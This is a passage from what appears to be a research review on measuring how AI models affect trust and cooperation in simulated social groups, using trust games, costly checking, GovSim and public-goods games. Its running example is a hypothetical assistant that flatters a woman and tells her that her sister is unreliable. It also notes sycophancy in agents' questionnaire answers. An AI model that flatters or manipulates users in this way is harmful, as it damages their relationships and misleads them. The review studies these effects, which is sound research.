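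The correlation between agents in the same run, which ranged from slightly below zero to 0.129, is more direct evidence of dependence. The standard correction divides the number of agents by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of agents per run and ρ (rho) is their correlation. With eight agents per run and the highest correlation, the design effect is about 1.9, so 64 agents in eight runs carry as much information as about 34 independent ones. The loss was smaller or absent in the other conditions. The correlation is probably higher between quarrelling sisters than between colleagues on a budget committee. Using one figure per run avoids having to guess it.

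Having very few runs limits what any statistical test can show. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. If all three runs with flattery are worse than all three without it, that division and its reverse are the two most extreme of the 20, so the p-value of an exact two-sided test is 2/20, or 0.10, and cannot be lower. Zheng and colleagues reached this limit in some of their comparisons and treat the version without their memory system as exploratory.

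### Random seeds

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. In principle, researchers could run both assistants with the same seed and subtract one outcome from the other, so that shared luck cancels out. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) uses an economic simulation to show that this works only when the paired outcomes are positively correlated. In the sisters' example, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the number of runs needed per arm from 63 to 32.

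That correlation is easily lost, even in simulations without language models. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains that once two runs differ, they use the same random numbers for different purposes. A number that determines whether one agent falls ill in the first run might determine whom another agent meets in the second. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) proposes tying each random number to a specific event, so that the event gets the same number in both runs.

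Even reusing the same random numbers would not keep runs with language models aligned. The model uses random numbers to choose each word from a list of likely ones, and the list depends on all the text in the prompt. Once the flattering assistant writes something that the neutral one did not, the model simulating the woman has a different prompt. The same random number can then select a different word, which changes every later prompt. Runs that start from the same saved evening may still have correlated outcomes because they share the same quarrel, but researchers have to measure that correlation.

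Replaying one evening 63 times also gives a precise answer only about that evening. A general claim about quarrels between sisters needs many different quarrels, each replayed with both assistants.

### Effects on people who never used the AI

The woman's sister has no contact with the assistant but gets fewer calls and no apology. Such an effect on a third party is called spillover. It can reach more people, for example if the sister complains to a cousin who then takes sides.

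Spillover can bias a comparison within one simulated town. In an invented example, half the residents get a flattering assistant. Their willingness to apologise averages 0.45, while that of their neighbours without one averages 0.50. In otherwise identical towns with no flattering assistant, both groups average 0.55. Comparing the two groups within the first town suggests that the assistant lowers its users' willingness to apologise by 0.05, but it actually lowers it by 0.10 and also lowers their neighbours' by 0.05. This problem arises whenever the comparison group interacts with the assistant's users. Researchers therefore need to assign the assistant's behaviour to whole towns and compare the neighbours with the same people in towns without the flattering assistant.

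Knox and colleagues extend the idea of spillover to society as a whole. They argue that as AI companions make up a larger share of people's relationships, a smaller share of the influence on each person comes from other humans. People's own companions would influence them directly, and other people's companions would influence them through friends and family. They suggest this could weaken the social pressure that changes norms, make people less aware of others' suffering, and leave the public open to manipulation by whoever controls the companions. Companions that give everyone similar advice might make people more alike, while agreeable ones might reinforce each person's eccentric beliefs.

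Knox and colleagues make a conceptual argument and present its causal links as hypotheses. One difficulty is that adding AI influence can lower the human share of influence even if people affect one another as much as before. Another is that the argument allows opinions to become either more alike or more varied, so almost any result would fit unless researchers specify in advance when to expect each. Researchers could test part of the argument in a simulated town by giving one resident a new opinion, tracking how many others adopt it through conversation, and repeating this in towns with and without AI companions.

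### Positive controls and placebos

If flattery doesn't change the simulated sisters' relationship, it may have no effect, or the simulation may be unable to show one. A positive control, which is a change that must have an effect if the testbed works, helps distinguish these possibilities. For example, one sister could empty their mother's bank account. If the other still trusts her with just as much money, the testbed cannot detect damage to trust, so its results are not evidence that flattery is harmless.

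A placebo is a change that should have no effect, such as giving the assistant a new name. It helps researchers check whether an effect comes from the behaviour being tested or just from changing the prompt, since even changes to a prompt's format can shift how much agents cooperate. If renaming the assistant reduces contact as much as flattery does, the researchers have no grounds to attribute the drop to flattery.

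In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) use a placebo of this kind in a simulated market for AI models. They switched benchmarks, the standard tests that rank AI models, from public to private and measured the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction. On three of the 13 benchmarks, the gap widened in all ten language-model runs. The switch changed both how the benchmarks weighted different skills and how results were reported. The placebo changed only the reporting, and each benchmark's gap then widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, roughly what chance would produce. This suggests that the change in weighting caused the gap to widen, at least in the simulation.

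### Does changing the situation change the group?

An experiment on conduct also needs simulated people who respond to their circumstances. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues, 2026) varied the situation of simulated teams. The teams had three, five, seven or nine members, with similar or diverse expertise, and had to generate ideas, choose between options, negotiate or carry out a plan. The study ran every combination in three simulators, for a total of 96 settings. Two of the simulators, Sotopia and TinyTroupe, give each agent its own role, while the third, Scripted, generates the whole conversation in a single process. Each setting had up to ten scenarios in Scripted and three in the others.

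GPT-4.1 played the team members, and GPT-5-chat judged the transcripts. The judge put each utterance into one of 12 categories, such as agreeing, giving a suggestion or showing tension, and checked short stretches of conversation for nine signs of good collaboration. Because there were many comparisons, a result counted as significant only if p was 0.0005 or less.

Task type had the clearest effect. For example, teams that had to carry out a plan paid more attention to time and technical coordination. The effect of team size depended on the simulator. In Scripted, larger teams showed steadily more consensus-building, while the other two simulators had no such steady trend. Diverse expertise had no significant effect, although with so few scenarios and such a strict threshold, the study could have missed a modest one.

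Disagreement, tension and antagonism were rare in all three simulators, and negotiation tasks did not strongly increase them. If negotiation should produce friction, the simulators failed a positive control. This would be a serious problem for the sisters' experiment, because it cannot test whether an assistant makes quarrels worse if the agents hardly ever quarrel.

The judge may have missed some of the friction. It gave each utterance only one label, so it could count an objection that ended with a proposal as a suggestion. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these labels and found 84.1 per cent correct on average, but they did not measure how many disagreements the judge missed. The study had no human teams for comparison, so it is unclear how much friction to expect from these tasks.

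### Counting the cost of incivility

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, manipulate conduct directly. Two agents debate a topic, such as whether museums should be free, and each tries to convince the other. The researchers vary how toxic the debate is and count the arguments exchanged before the agents agree. Each debate is a separate run, with up to 1,000 per condition. The averages were:

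| Model | No toxicity | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 9.45 | 11.48 | 11.82 | – |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 7.69 | 10.91 | 12.53 | 13.37 |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 8.28 | 15.12 | 13.12 | 20.11 |

The LLaMA figures come from an earlier study by Mangold, with about 230 debates per condition. Because of LLaMA's refusals, there were too few heavily toxic debates to analyse.

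Toxicity lengthened debates in every model, and with 1,000 debates per condition, chance cannot explain Mistral's increase of almost 12 arguments. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that larger models may withstand toxicity better. The evidence for this is mixed, because moderate toxicity lengthened GPT-OSS's debates slightly more than those of the much smaller Mistral (63 against 58 per cent). The three models also come from different developers, so they differ in much more than size.

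Toxicity also made the length of debates less predictable. For Mistral, the variance in length (the square of the standard deviation) rose from 9 without toxicity to about 260 with heavy toxicity. A team that planned its experiment from polite debates alone would expect to need about 140 runs per arm to detect a difference of one argument. If one arm had heavy toxicity, the team would need about 2,100 runs per arm.

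The cause of the delay is less certain than the delay itself. Toxic agents won 60 to 75 per cent of their debates, depending on the model and the side they argued. An instruction to be toxic may also make an agent more stubborn, and an agent that refuses to concede will both prolong debates and win more of them. Comparing toxic agents with equally stubborn but polite ones would help separate the effects of toxicity and stubbornness. Longer debates are also not always worse. Language models tend to agree too readily, so some of the extra arguments may reflect healthy resistance.

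Each simulation ends when the agents agree, so the extra arguments measure how much incivility delays agreement within one conversation. To find out whether incivility damages a relationship, researchers would have to bring the same two agents back the next day, with their memories of the insults, and see how well they work together when both are polite.

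## How can trust be measured in a simulation?

Suppose an assistant spends a month telling a simulated woman that her sister is unreliable. Researchers can test whether she now trusts her sister less by giving her a questionnaire, measuring how much money she will entrust to her sister, or counting how often she pays to check up on her sister. These methods can produce different results for the same agent.

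### Asking the agent

Psychologists measure trust between people with questionnaires such as Rempel's trust scale, designed for partners in close relationships. One version has 18 questions about the partner's dependability and predictability and the respondent's faith in the partner, each answered on a seven-point scale. Researchers can put the same questions to a simulated person at almost no cost. But she risks nothing by how she answers, and the model that generates her answers may simply produce agreeable ones.

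A model's statements about trust can also differ from its behaviour. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models which kinds of people would be more trusting, for example by age or political views. Each model then role-played 50 such people in a game about trusting a stranger with money. The researchers compared the predicted order of the groups with the order in the game, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The median correlation across nine traits ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the form of the question. Explaining the rules of the game first did not reliably improve the match. Because the questions were about groups, the results are only indirect evidence about an agent's trust in one particular partner.

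A judge can instead infer trust from a conversation. In the pilot *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly inferred that a professor's trust in a student was strained after a second missed deadline, but it also attributed a request to the professor that he had never made.

### The trust game

Joyce Berg and colleagues introduced the trust game in 1995. One player, the trustor, starts with $10 and sends any amount N to the other player, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns any part of it, R. The payoffs are:

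trustor = 10 − N + R

trustee = 3N − R

If the woman sends $6, her sister receives $18. If her sister returns $9, the woman ends up with $13 and her sister with $9. If her sister keeps everything, the woman ends up with $4. A purely selfish trustee would return nothing in a single game, so a trustor who expected this would send nothing. In practice, people typically send about half.

Researchers treat the amount sent in the trust game as a measure of trust, but it may also reflect generosity. The dictator game separates the two because the recipient cannot return anything. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play both games as 53 invented people and compared the results with an earlier human experiment.

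| | Trust game | Dictator game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

People and GPT-4 both sent more when they could get something back, but for people the difference was 40 per cent of the amount they sent in the trust game, compared with only 9 per cent for GPT-4. Most of what looks like trust in GPT-4 may therefore be generosity, or a habit of giving a little over half.

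Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's trust behaviour closely resembles that of people. Part of their evidence was that GPT-4's characters, like people, were more willing to take a chance on another player (72 per cent) than to take a gamble with the same odds (21 per cent). Among people, the figures were 54 and 29 per cent. Smaller models matched people less well. The team also used the models' stated reasons as evidence that the amounts were not random. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that such reasons do not reliably explain what a model does.

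*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard with data from 82 women. In a single game, the models and the women all sent about half of their points, but the models then returned 23 to 32 per cent of what they could, compared with 17 per cent for the women.

The largest gap between humans and models appeared when the same partners played six rounds. If a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, a human sender raised the next transfer by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely reacted, and Claude sent slightly less. A testbed for relationship effects needs this reaction, because an agent that ignores how its partner treats it cannot show trust breaking down. The model data were collected between November 2023 and January 2024, however, and newer models may react more.

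Instructions also strongly affect how much an agent sends. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, paired models with a program that always returned a fixed share. When told to maximise its profit, OpenAI's o3-mini earned 40 per cent of the possible $300 over ten rounds with a program that returned everything, compared with the 33 per cent it would have earned by sending nothing. When told to seek risk, it earned nothing with a program that returned nothing, which means it sent all its money in every round. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted better, earning 75 and 57 per cent of the maximum in the same two settings. Researchers can therefore compare the amounts agents send only when the agents have the same instructions.

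### Paying to check a teammate

A simulation can measure trust by letting agents pay a small fee to check whether others have done what they were supposed to do, and recording whether they decline. For example, a woman might be able to pay to confirm that her sister has settled their mother's care bill. If she skips the check, she is relying on her sister to have paid.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, turns this idea into an escape-room game for four agents. The team escapes if one agent submits the correct four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part of the password. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents support an answer but not the answer itself.

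Each agent starts with four coins. In each round it can pass, pay one coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent that escapes scores the coins it has left, and the others score nothing.

Three of the agents, A, B and C, are copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines when its answer is wrong. D always has the fourth puzzle, so any check of that puzzle is a check on D. The game never announces D's errors, so the others have to infer them from conflicting answers or from the death of a volunteer.

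In a simplified case, suppose A still has four coins, is about to volunteer, and is sure of every answer except D's. If p is the chance that D is wrong, A can expect 4 × (1 − p) coins without a check and 3 coins with one. Checking is worthwhile only if p is above 25 per cent. With two coins left, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, so an agent might stop checking because it has less to lose, even if its opinion of D has not changed.

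Models also differ in how cautious they are with strangers, so Chen compares each model with a memoryless version of itself. The memoryless version reasons normally during a game but carries nothing over to the next, while the version with memory carries over a running summary. Chen tracks the number of checks per game and the share aimed at D.

### Formation, breakage and recovery

Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.86 checks per game without memory and 1.33 when it had memory and D was always right, a drop of 73 per cent. The table gives the results for all six models, including runs in which D was wrong only in the first game.

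| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Change | Checks after one early failure | Share aimed at D: no memory → after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 | 3% → 28% |
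| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 | 26% → 22% |

The four larger models formed trust by this measure, while Gemini Flash kept checking almost as often as before. These results come from only five runs per model with a reliable D, and ten for each pattern of failures. Chen calculates confidence intervals using each run as a unit, but these tend to be too narrow with so few runs. The drops in checking for the four larger models are big enough to be convincing. Differences between models are much less certain, and Chen treats them as descriptive.

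After an early failure by D, Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro did not reduce their checks as much as they did when D was reliable. GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro also concentrated their checks on D. Opus made about 0.8 more checks per game than in runs with a reliable D, and nearly half of the extra checks were aimed at D, compared with only 12 per cent of all its checks in those runs. Chen, though, says that Opus rechecked the whole team rather than focusing on D, because the share of its checks aimed at D was the same as without memory.

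To break trust that had already formed, Chen made D fail in games 4 and 5, after three correct answers. Opus then averaged 2.51 checks per game instead of 1.33, and Sonnet 2.87 instead of 2.20. The models checked D less as it gave correct answers again, but most did not return to their earlier low within the 11 games. With a partner that had made no mistakes, they reduced their checking within a few games.

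Two failures in a row did more lasting damage to trust than two spread apart, at least when the first came at the start. The difference showed in where the agents directed their checks, since the number of checks was nearly the same.

| D's wrong answers | Opus: checks | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
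| Games 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |
| Games 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |

The averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat because they cover the nine games in which D was right, and not all of these came after both failures. When D failed in games 1 and 2, all nine did. When it failed in games 1 and 5, three of the nine came after only one failure, and when it failed in games 4 and 5, three came before any failure. The averaging probably does not explain the whole difference, since Chen's game-by-game results also show suspicion fading faster after failures that were spread out, most clearly in the two Claude models.

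The timing of the failures also mattered. In the last three games, Opus aimed 55 per cent of its checks at D if the two failures had come at the start, and 39 per cent if they had come after a good record. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 82 per cent after early failures and 92 per cent after later ones. Perhaps Opus gives less weight to failures that follow a good record and GPT-5.1 gives them more, but ten runs per condition are too few to settle that.

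### What trust was worth in the game

GPT-5.1 scored highest in every condition, ranging from 3.80 coins per agent with a reliable D to 2.60 after three early failures. Gemini Flash scored lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17. Its agents volunteered so rarely that 99 per cent of their deaths came from the penalty for not volunteering. Gemini Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 with a reliable D (3.79) but fell to 1.92 after two early failures, while Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

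Chen concludes that constant checking does not guarantee safety. That is true in this game, which penalises delay and in which D was right in at least eight of 11 games. Checking would be more useful with a less reliable teammate. The scores also do not show that learning to trust increases earnings. With a reliable D, GPT-5.4-mini earned 3.44 coins, more than either Claude model, although its checking fell less than theirs because it had checked little from the start.

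### Are fewer checks a sign of trust?

Construct validity is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. Chen considers several other reasons why an agent might check less.

One objection to treating fewer checks as a sign of trust is that the agents may only be learning to save money. Chen replies that an agent that was only saving money would check less regardless of D's record. This reply is persuasive for GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro, which checked more after a single failure and aimed more of those checks at D. It is weaker for Sonnet, which made 2.20 checks per game with a perfect D and 2.19 with a D that had failed once. Most of the drop in Sonnet's checking seems to come simply from having a memory. Sonnet's checks show suspicion only when it aims more of them at D after two early failures, or makes more of them after a later betrayal.

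The agents might also be updating on the evidence in the ordinary way. A simple method is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to D's record, then divide the number of correct answers by the total. After two failures in 11 games, the estimate is (9 + 1) / (11 + 2), or 77 per cent, regardless of when the failures occurred. Chen argues that agents which react more to clustered failures must be doing something else. Such a reaction rules out simple counting, but not a more sophisticated calculation, because two failures in a row may suggest a lasting fault, while two far apart look like occasional slips.

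Chen also says that acting on a partner's record is trust even if it is ordinary updating. This is reasonable for trust in a partner's competence. But D makes arithmetic errors and never betrays anyone for its own gain, so the experiment reveals little about trust in a partner's integrity. D's failures are more like the woman's sister forgetting to pay a bill than like her stealing the money.

The memory summary may also work as an instruction. An agent that reads in it that checking is unnecessary may obey without weighing D's record. Chen argues that the summary must carry information about reliability, because the memoryless version has the same prompt and checks far more. But an instruction not to check would produce the same difference. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by replacing the summary with a bare list of past results. Chen quotes agents that cite D's record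 as their reason for not checking, but stated reasons are as doubtful here as in the trust game.

Shorter games may also explain part of the drop. Without memory, agents mostly check D in the second and third rounds, so a team that escapes in one round will rarely check D, whatever it thinks of D. One Opus agent observed that everyone was now escaping in a single round. Escaping that fast still means relying on unchecked answers, so it is consistent with trust in the team. Trust in D specifically is harder to establish, since judging by the figures, about 70 per cent of the drop for Opus was in checks on the other agents.

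Chen's measure is therefore good evidence that most of these models rely more on a team that has done well. A further test would replace D with a stranger after several successful games. Agents that trusted D in particular should start checking the newcomer, while agents that had only learned a routine should carry on as before.

### Do the measures agree?

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) directly compared measures of trust in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*. They built trust between two copies of the same model by having them make small talk, giving them a prewritten friendly conversation, or giving them instructions that described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. Some pairs had both the instructions and the small talk. Counting all the variations, the researchers tried 24 versions on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

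The researchers then measured trust with Rempel's scale, investment games similar to the trust game, and a persuasion test. In this test, one copy argued against the other's usual answer to a contested question, and the researchers recorded whether the other changed its answer. The argument was identical in every version, so any difference in the results came from the conversation or instructions before it.

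Averaged across the models, small talk raised ratings of faith by 7 to 15 percentage points and persuasion on contested questions by 16 to 18 points. Its effect on investments of up to $100,000 ranged from a 10-point fall to a 6-point rise. Across the 24 versions, the two persuasion tests were closely correlated (0.88), and the three parts of the questionnaire were moderately correlated with one another (0.34 to 0.64). Correlations between different types of measure ranged from −0.54 to 0.13.

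With 24 versions, a correlation needs to be about 0.4 in either direction to be statistically significant. Only two of the 21 correlations between different types of measure reach that level. Both are negative, and both are between the questionnaire and investments of up to $1,000. This is fairly good evidence that the measures do not rise together, but weaker evidence that one falls as another rises.

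Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high questionnaire scores are due in large part to social cues and sycophancy. Their persuasion test is also ambiguous, because any preceding conversation might make a model more likely to change its answer. Merely telling a model that it was talking to another AI raised persuasion on contested questions by only about 1 point, so that condition is a good control for the instructions. The small talk would need a separate control, such as an equally long exchange without friendliness.

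For the sisters, the right measure depends on the kind of reliance being studied. To learn whether the woman would lend her sister money, researchers should watch whether she does. The persuasion test is a closer match for whether she accepts the assistant's account of a quarrel. A rise in one kind of reliance is no reason to expect a rise in the other.

### From AI agents to people

Chen's results and those of Buyl and colleagues concern trust between AI agents. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes a person using an AI as the trustor, who delegates a task, and the AI as the trustee, which determines how well that trust is honoured. Because the roles differ, how often Opus checks a teammate is not evidence of how often a person would check Opus.

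Researchers could adapt costly verification for people by requiring them to spend a little money or time to check an assistant's answers. They would compare people who had used the assistant for a month with people who were new to it. To measure trust between two sisters, they would need a different task, in which one sister could spend money or time to check what the other had done. Together, the two tasks would show whether a month with the assistant made her check her sister more and the assistant less.

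## How can cooperation be measured in a simulation?

Researchers usually measure cooperation by having agents play games. They measure it separately from trust because one person can trust another without cooperating with them. For example, a woman can trust her sister completely and still leave her to look after their mother every weekend.

### Two sisters and a shared lake

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a woman and her sister each decide every weekend whether to do their share of the caring. The first number in each cell is the woman's payoff, and the second is her sister's.

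| | Sister helps | Sister holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman helps** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Woman holds back** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jung and Hoey, 2017) uses these payoffs in some of its simulations. Other numbers would also work, as long as holding back while the other helps gives the highest payoff, followed by both helping, both holding back, and helping alone. On any one weekend, each sister gains by holding back, whatever the other does. But if both hold back, each gets 1 instead of the 2 she would get if both helped.

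Repeating the game gives them a reason to help. If the sister starts by helping and then copies whatever the woman did last time, the woman earns 20 over ten weekends by always helping and only 12 by never helping. The repeated game can also show how one sister responds to the other, such as how quickly she retaliates and whether she forgives. A cooperation rate alone cannot show this, because a woman who helps on six weekends out of ten may do so whatever her sister does. Researchers have to compare how often she helps after weekends when her sister helped and after weekends when her sister did not.

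In a shared-resource game, several agents draw on something that regrows, such as the fish in a lake. An agent that takes extra keeps all of it, while everyone shares the damage to the stock. The game can show whether a group restrains its greediest member and who suffers if the group fails to. It reveals less about the relationship between any two agents, because each agent is responding to the whole group.

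### Replacing one member of a group

Researchers can measure how a target AI affects a group by replacing one member with it and keeping the others fixed. This design comes from Melting Pot, a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a 2024 contest that adapted the design to language models. The organisers wrote background players with set habits, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only with cooperators. The agent under test joined a majority of these players in "visitor" scenarios, while copies of it formed the majority in "resident" scenarios.

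Measuring the effect of this kind of swap requires at least two numbers, the newcomer's return and the return of everyone else. Suppose five agents play the prisoner's dilemma above in pairs, so that each plays four games per round. The four residents always cooperate, and the newcomer either always cooperates or always defects.

| Fifth agent | Its own return | The four residents' total | Group total |
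|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Defector | 12 | 24 | 36 |

The defector earns 50 per cent more than the cooperator, but for the 4 points it gains per round, the residents lose 8. Its advantage also depends on how the residents respond. If they stopped cooperating with the defector after the first round, it would earn 48 points over ten rounds, compared with 80 for a cooperator. A test that includes only residents who always cooperate would therefore reward exploitation.

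In the Concordia contest, 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation, including haggling over fruit and organising a strike. The organisers hid the final scenarios from the teams. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the agents averaged 0.426, and only five clearly beat a simple "rational" agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. The published scores cover only the submitted agents and don't show separately what the background players earned.

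### GovSim and its successors

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

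The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3 per cent). Most of the others usually exhausted it in the first month or two.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a version of the newcomer test. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell to 5 runs out of 15, a drop that could easily be chance. The average catch per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8 tons, and equality, where 100 means identical catches, fell from 94.4 to 71.7. These averages do not separate the newcomer's catch from the residents'. The comparison runs had no newcomer, so some of the decline may have come from adding any agent that had missed the earlier discussions. A newcomer without the selfish instructions would have been a better control.

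Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reports more encouraging results from SovSim, a similar game played by groups of four agents. When all four had equal power, GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o preserved the resource in all five of their runs. But GPT-4o managed only 53 per cent in GovSim, which suggests that SovSim is easier. One reason may be that SovSim also pays every agent a quarter of whatever remains in the pool, so an agent that takes more reduces its own payment from the pool. In GovSim, an agent's reward is only what it takes.

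Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the fishery harsher. Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish per round, and one that cannot cover this from its catch or savings drops out for good. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Even with plenty of fish, only 21 of 40 groups completed 12 rounds without anyone starving. When agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them, 30 of 40 did. The difference is promising but uncertain, since the p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.21 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. When the lake could not feed everyone, the success rate was 0 per cent without laws and 2.5 per cent with them.

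The agents in these experiments start out only as fellow fishermen or citizens. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to the sisters' case by using GovSim with agents whose relations the researchers set in advance. Every agent in a team runs on the same model, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a relation from differences in ability.

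### Paying to reward and punish

Cooperation often depends on whether people will go to some trouble to enforce it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with SanctSim, a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among all seven, so an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes.

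Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group get 20 extra tokens, which they can spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes three from the target.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
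| People (earlier experiment) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.28 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.07 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.57 | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed as much as people did, but they mostly rewarded one another, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. Measuring only contributions would miss this difference, which would matter in a study of whether an assistant makes people more vindictive.

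Contributions also don't show how well off the agents end up. With o3-mini on medium effort, all the agents joined the sanctioning group, and their contributions alone would have left each with about 46.6 tokens per round. They ended up with 41.5, little more than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must account for the loss.

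Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. Jin, in *Testing LLM cooperation in Multi-Agent Simulation*, a talk about GovSim, SanctSim and a third environment called MoralSim, likewise says that advanced reasoning can lead to exploitation. The evidence is mixed. The reasoning models in SanctSim contributed less on average, but they also differ from the others in training and size. o3-mini contributed more at higher levels of reasoning effort. In Rehm's fishery without enough fish, extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, but it also had a downside for the groups, as explained below.

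### How much of the outcome is in the prompt?

Robert Putnam's theory of social capital holds that networks, trust and norms of reciprocity help communities solve shared problems. *From Blueprint to Reality* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents SocaSim, a simulation of this theory. In the cooperation experiment, 20 agents with profiles of older Chinese adults interact for 25 rounds. Each agent has separate scores out of 5 for trust in a particular partner, trust in the community generally, and the strength of its norm of reciprocity.

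When one agent proposes a joint task, its neighbours accept or reject it. Those that accept then decide privately whether to keep their word, and the task succeeds if more than half of them do. Separating the two decisions makes it possible to measure both how often an agent agrees to help and how often it follows through. For example, if a woman accepts nine of ten requests from her sister and honours five, while a cousin accepts five and honours all of them, both have helped five times, but the woman has broken four promises.

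Over the 25 rounds, the cooperation rate rose to 0.795. Network density, or the share of possible ties that exist, rose from 0.158 to 0.342, and general trust rose from 2.46 to 3.47. Ling and colleagues report a correlation of 0.993 between density and cooperation, and treat the pattern as a replication of Putnam's theory. However, any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other.

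A bigger problem is that the theory's main loop, in which trust leads to cooperation and cooperation to trust, is largely built into the simulation. When an agent decides whether to cooperate, its prompt includes all three scores and a question about how reliable the partner is. At the second stage, the prompt also includes the expected share of others who will keep their word and an instruction to weigh immediate gain against long-term trust and guilt. Kept promises then raise the trust score that appears in the next prompt. GPT-4 and GLM-4 produced similar patterns, but both followed the same design.

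Ling and colleagues also compared the agents with 20 real older adults, and the two groups' average answers across eight scenarios correlated at 0.974. But the question was whether they would use a smart care platform, and each scenario stated whether neighbours were close, whether a trusted source recommended the platform, and whether people helped one another. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether people would keep promises as the agents did. A more direct test of the simulation would shuffle the trust scores between agents but leave their histories unchanged. If cooperation followed the shuffled scores, it would depend on the numbers in the prompt rather than on the agents' experience of one another.

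Other testbeds have a milder form of this problem. GovSim's survival times improved when agents received a prompt based on universalisation, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this prompt tells agents the exact catch limit that will make stocks fall if everyone exceeds it. The improvement may therefore come as much from being given this number as from moral reasoning. In Rehm's experiments, one sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent.

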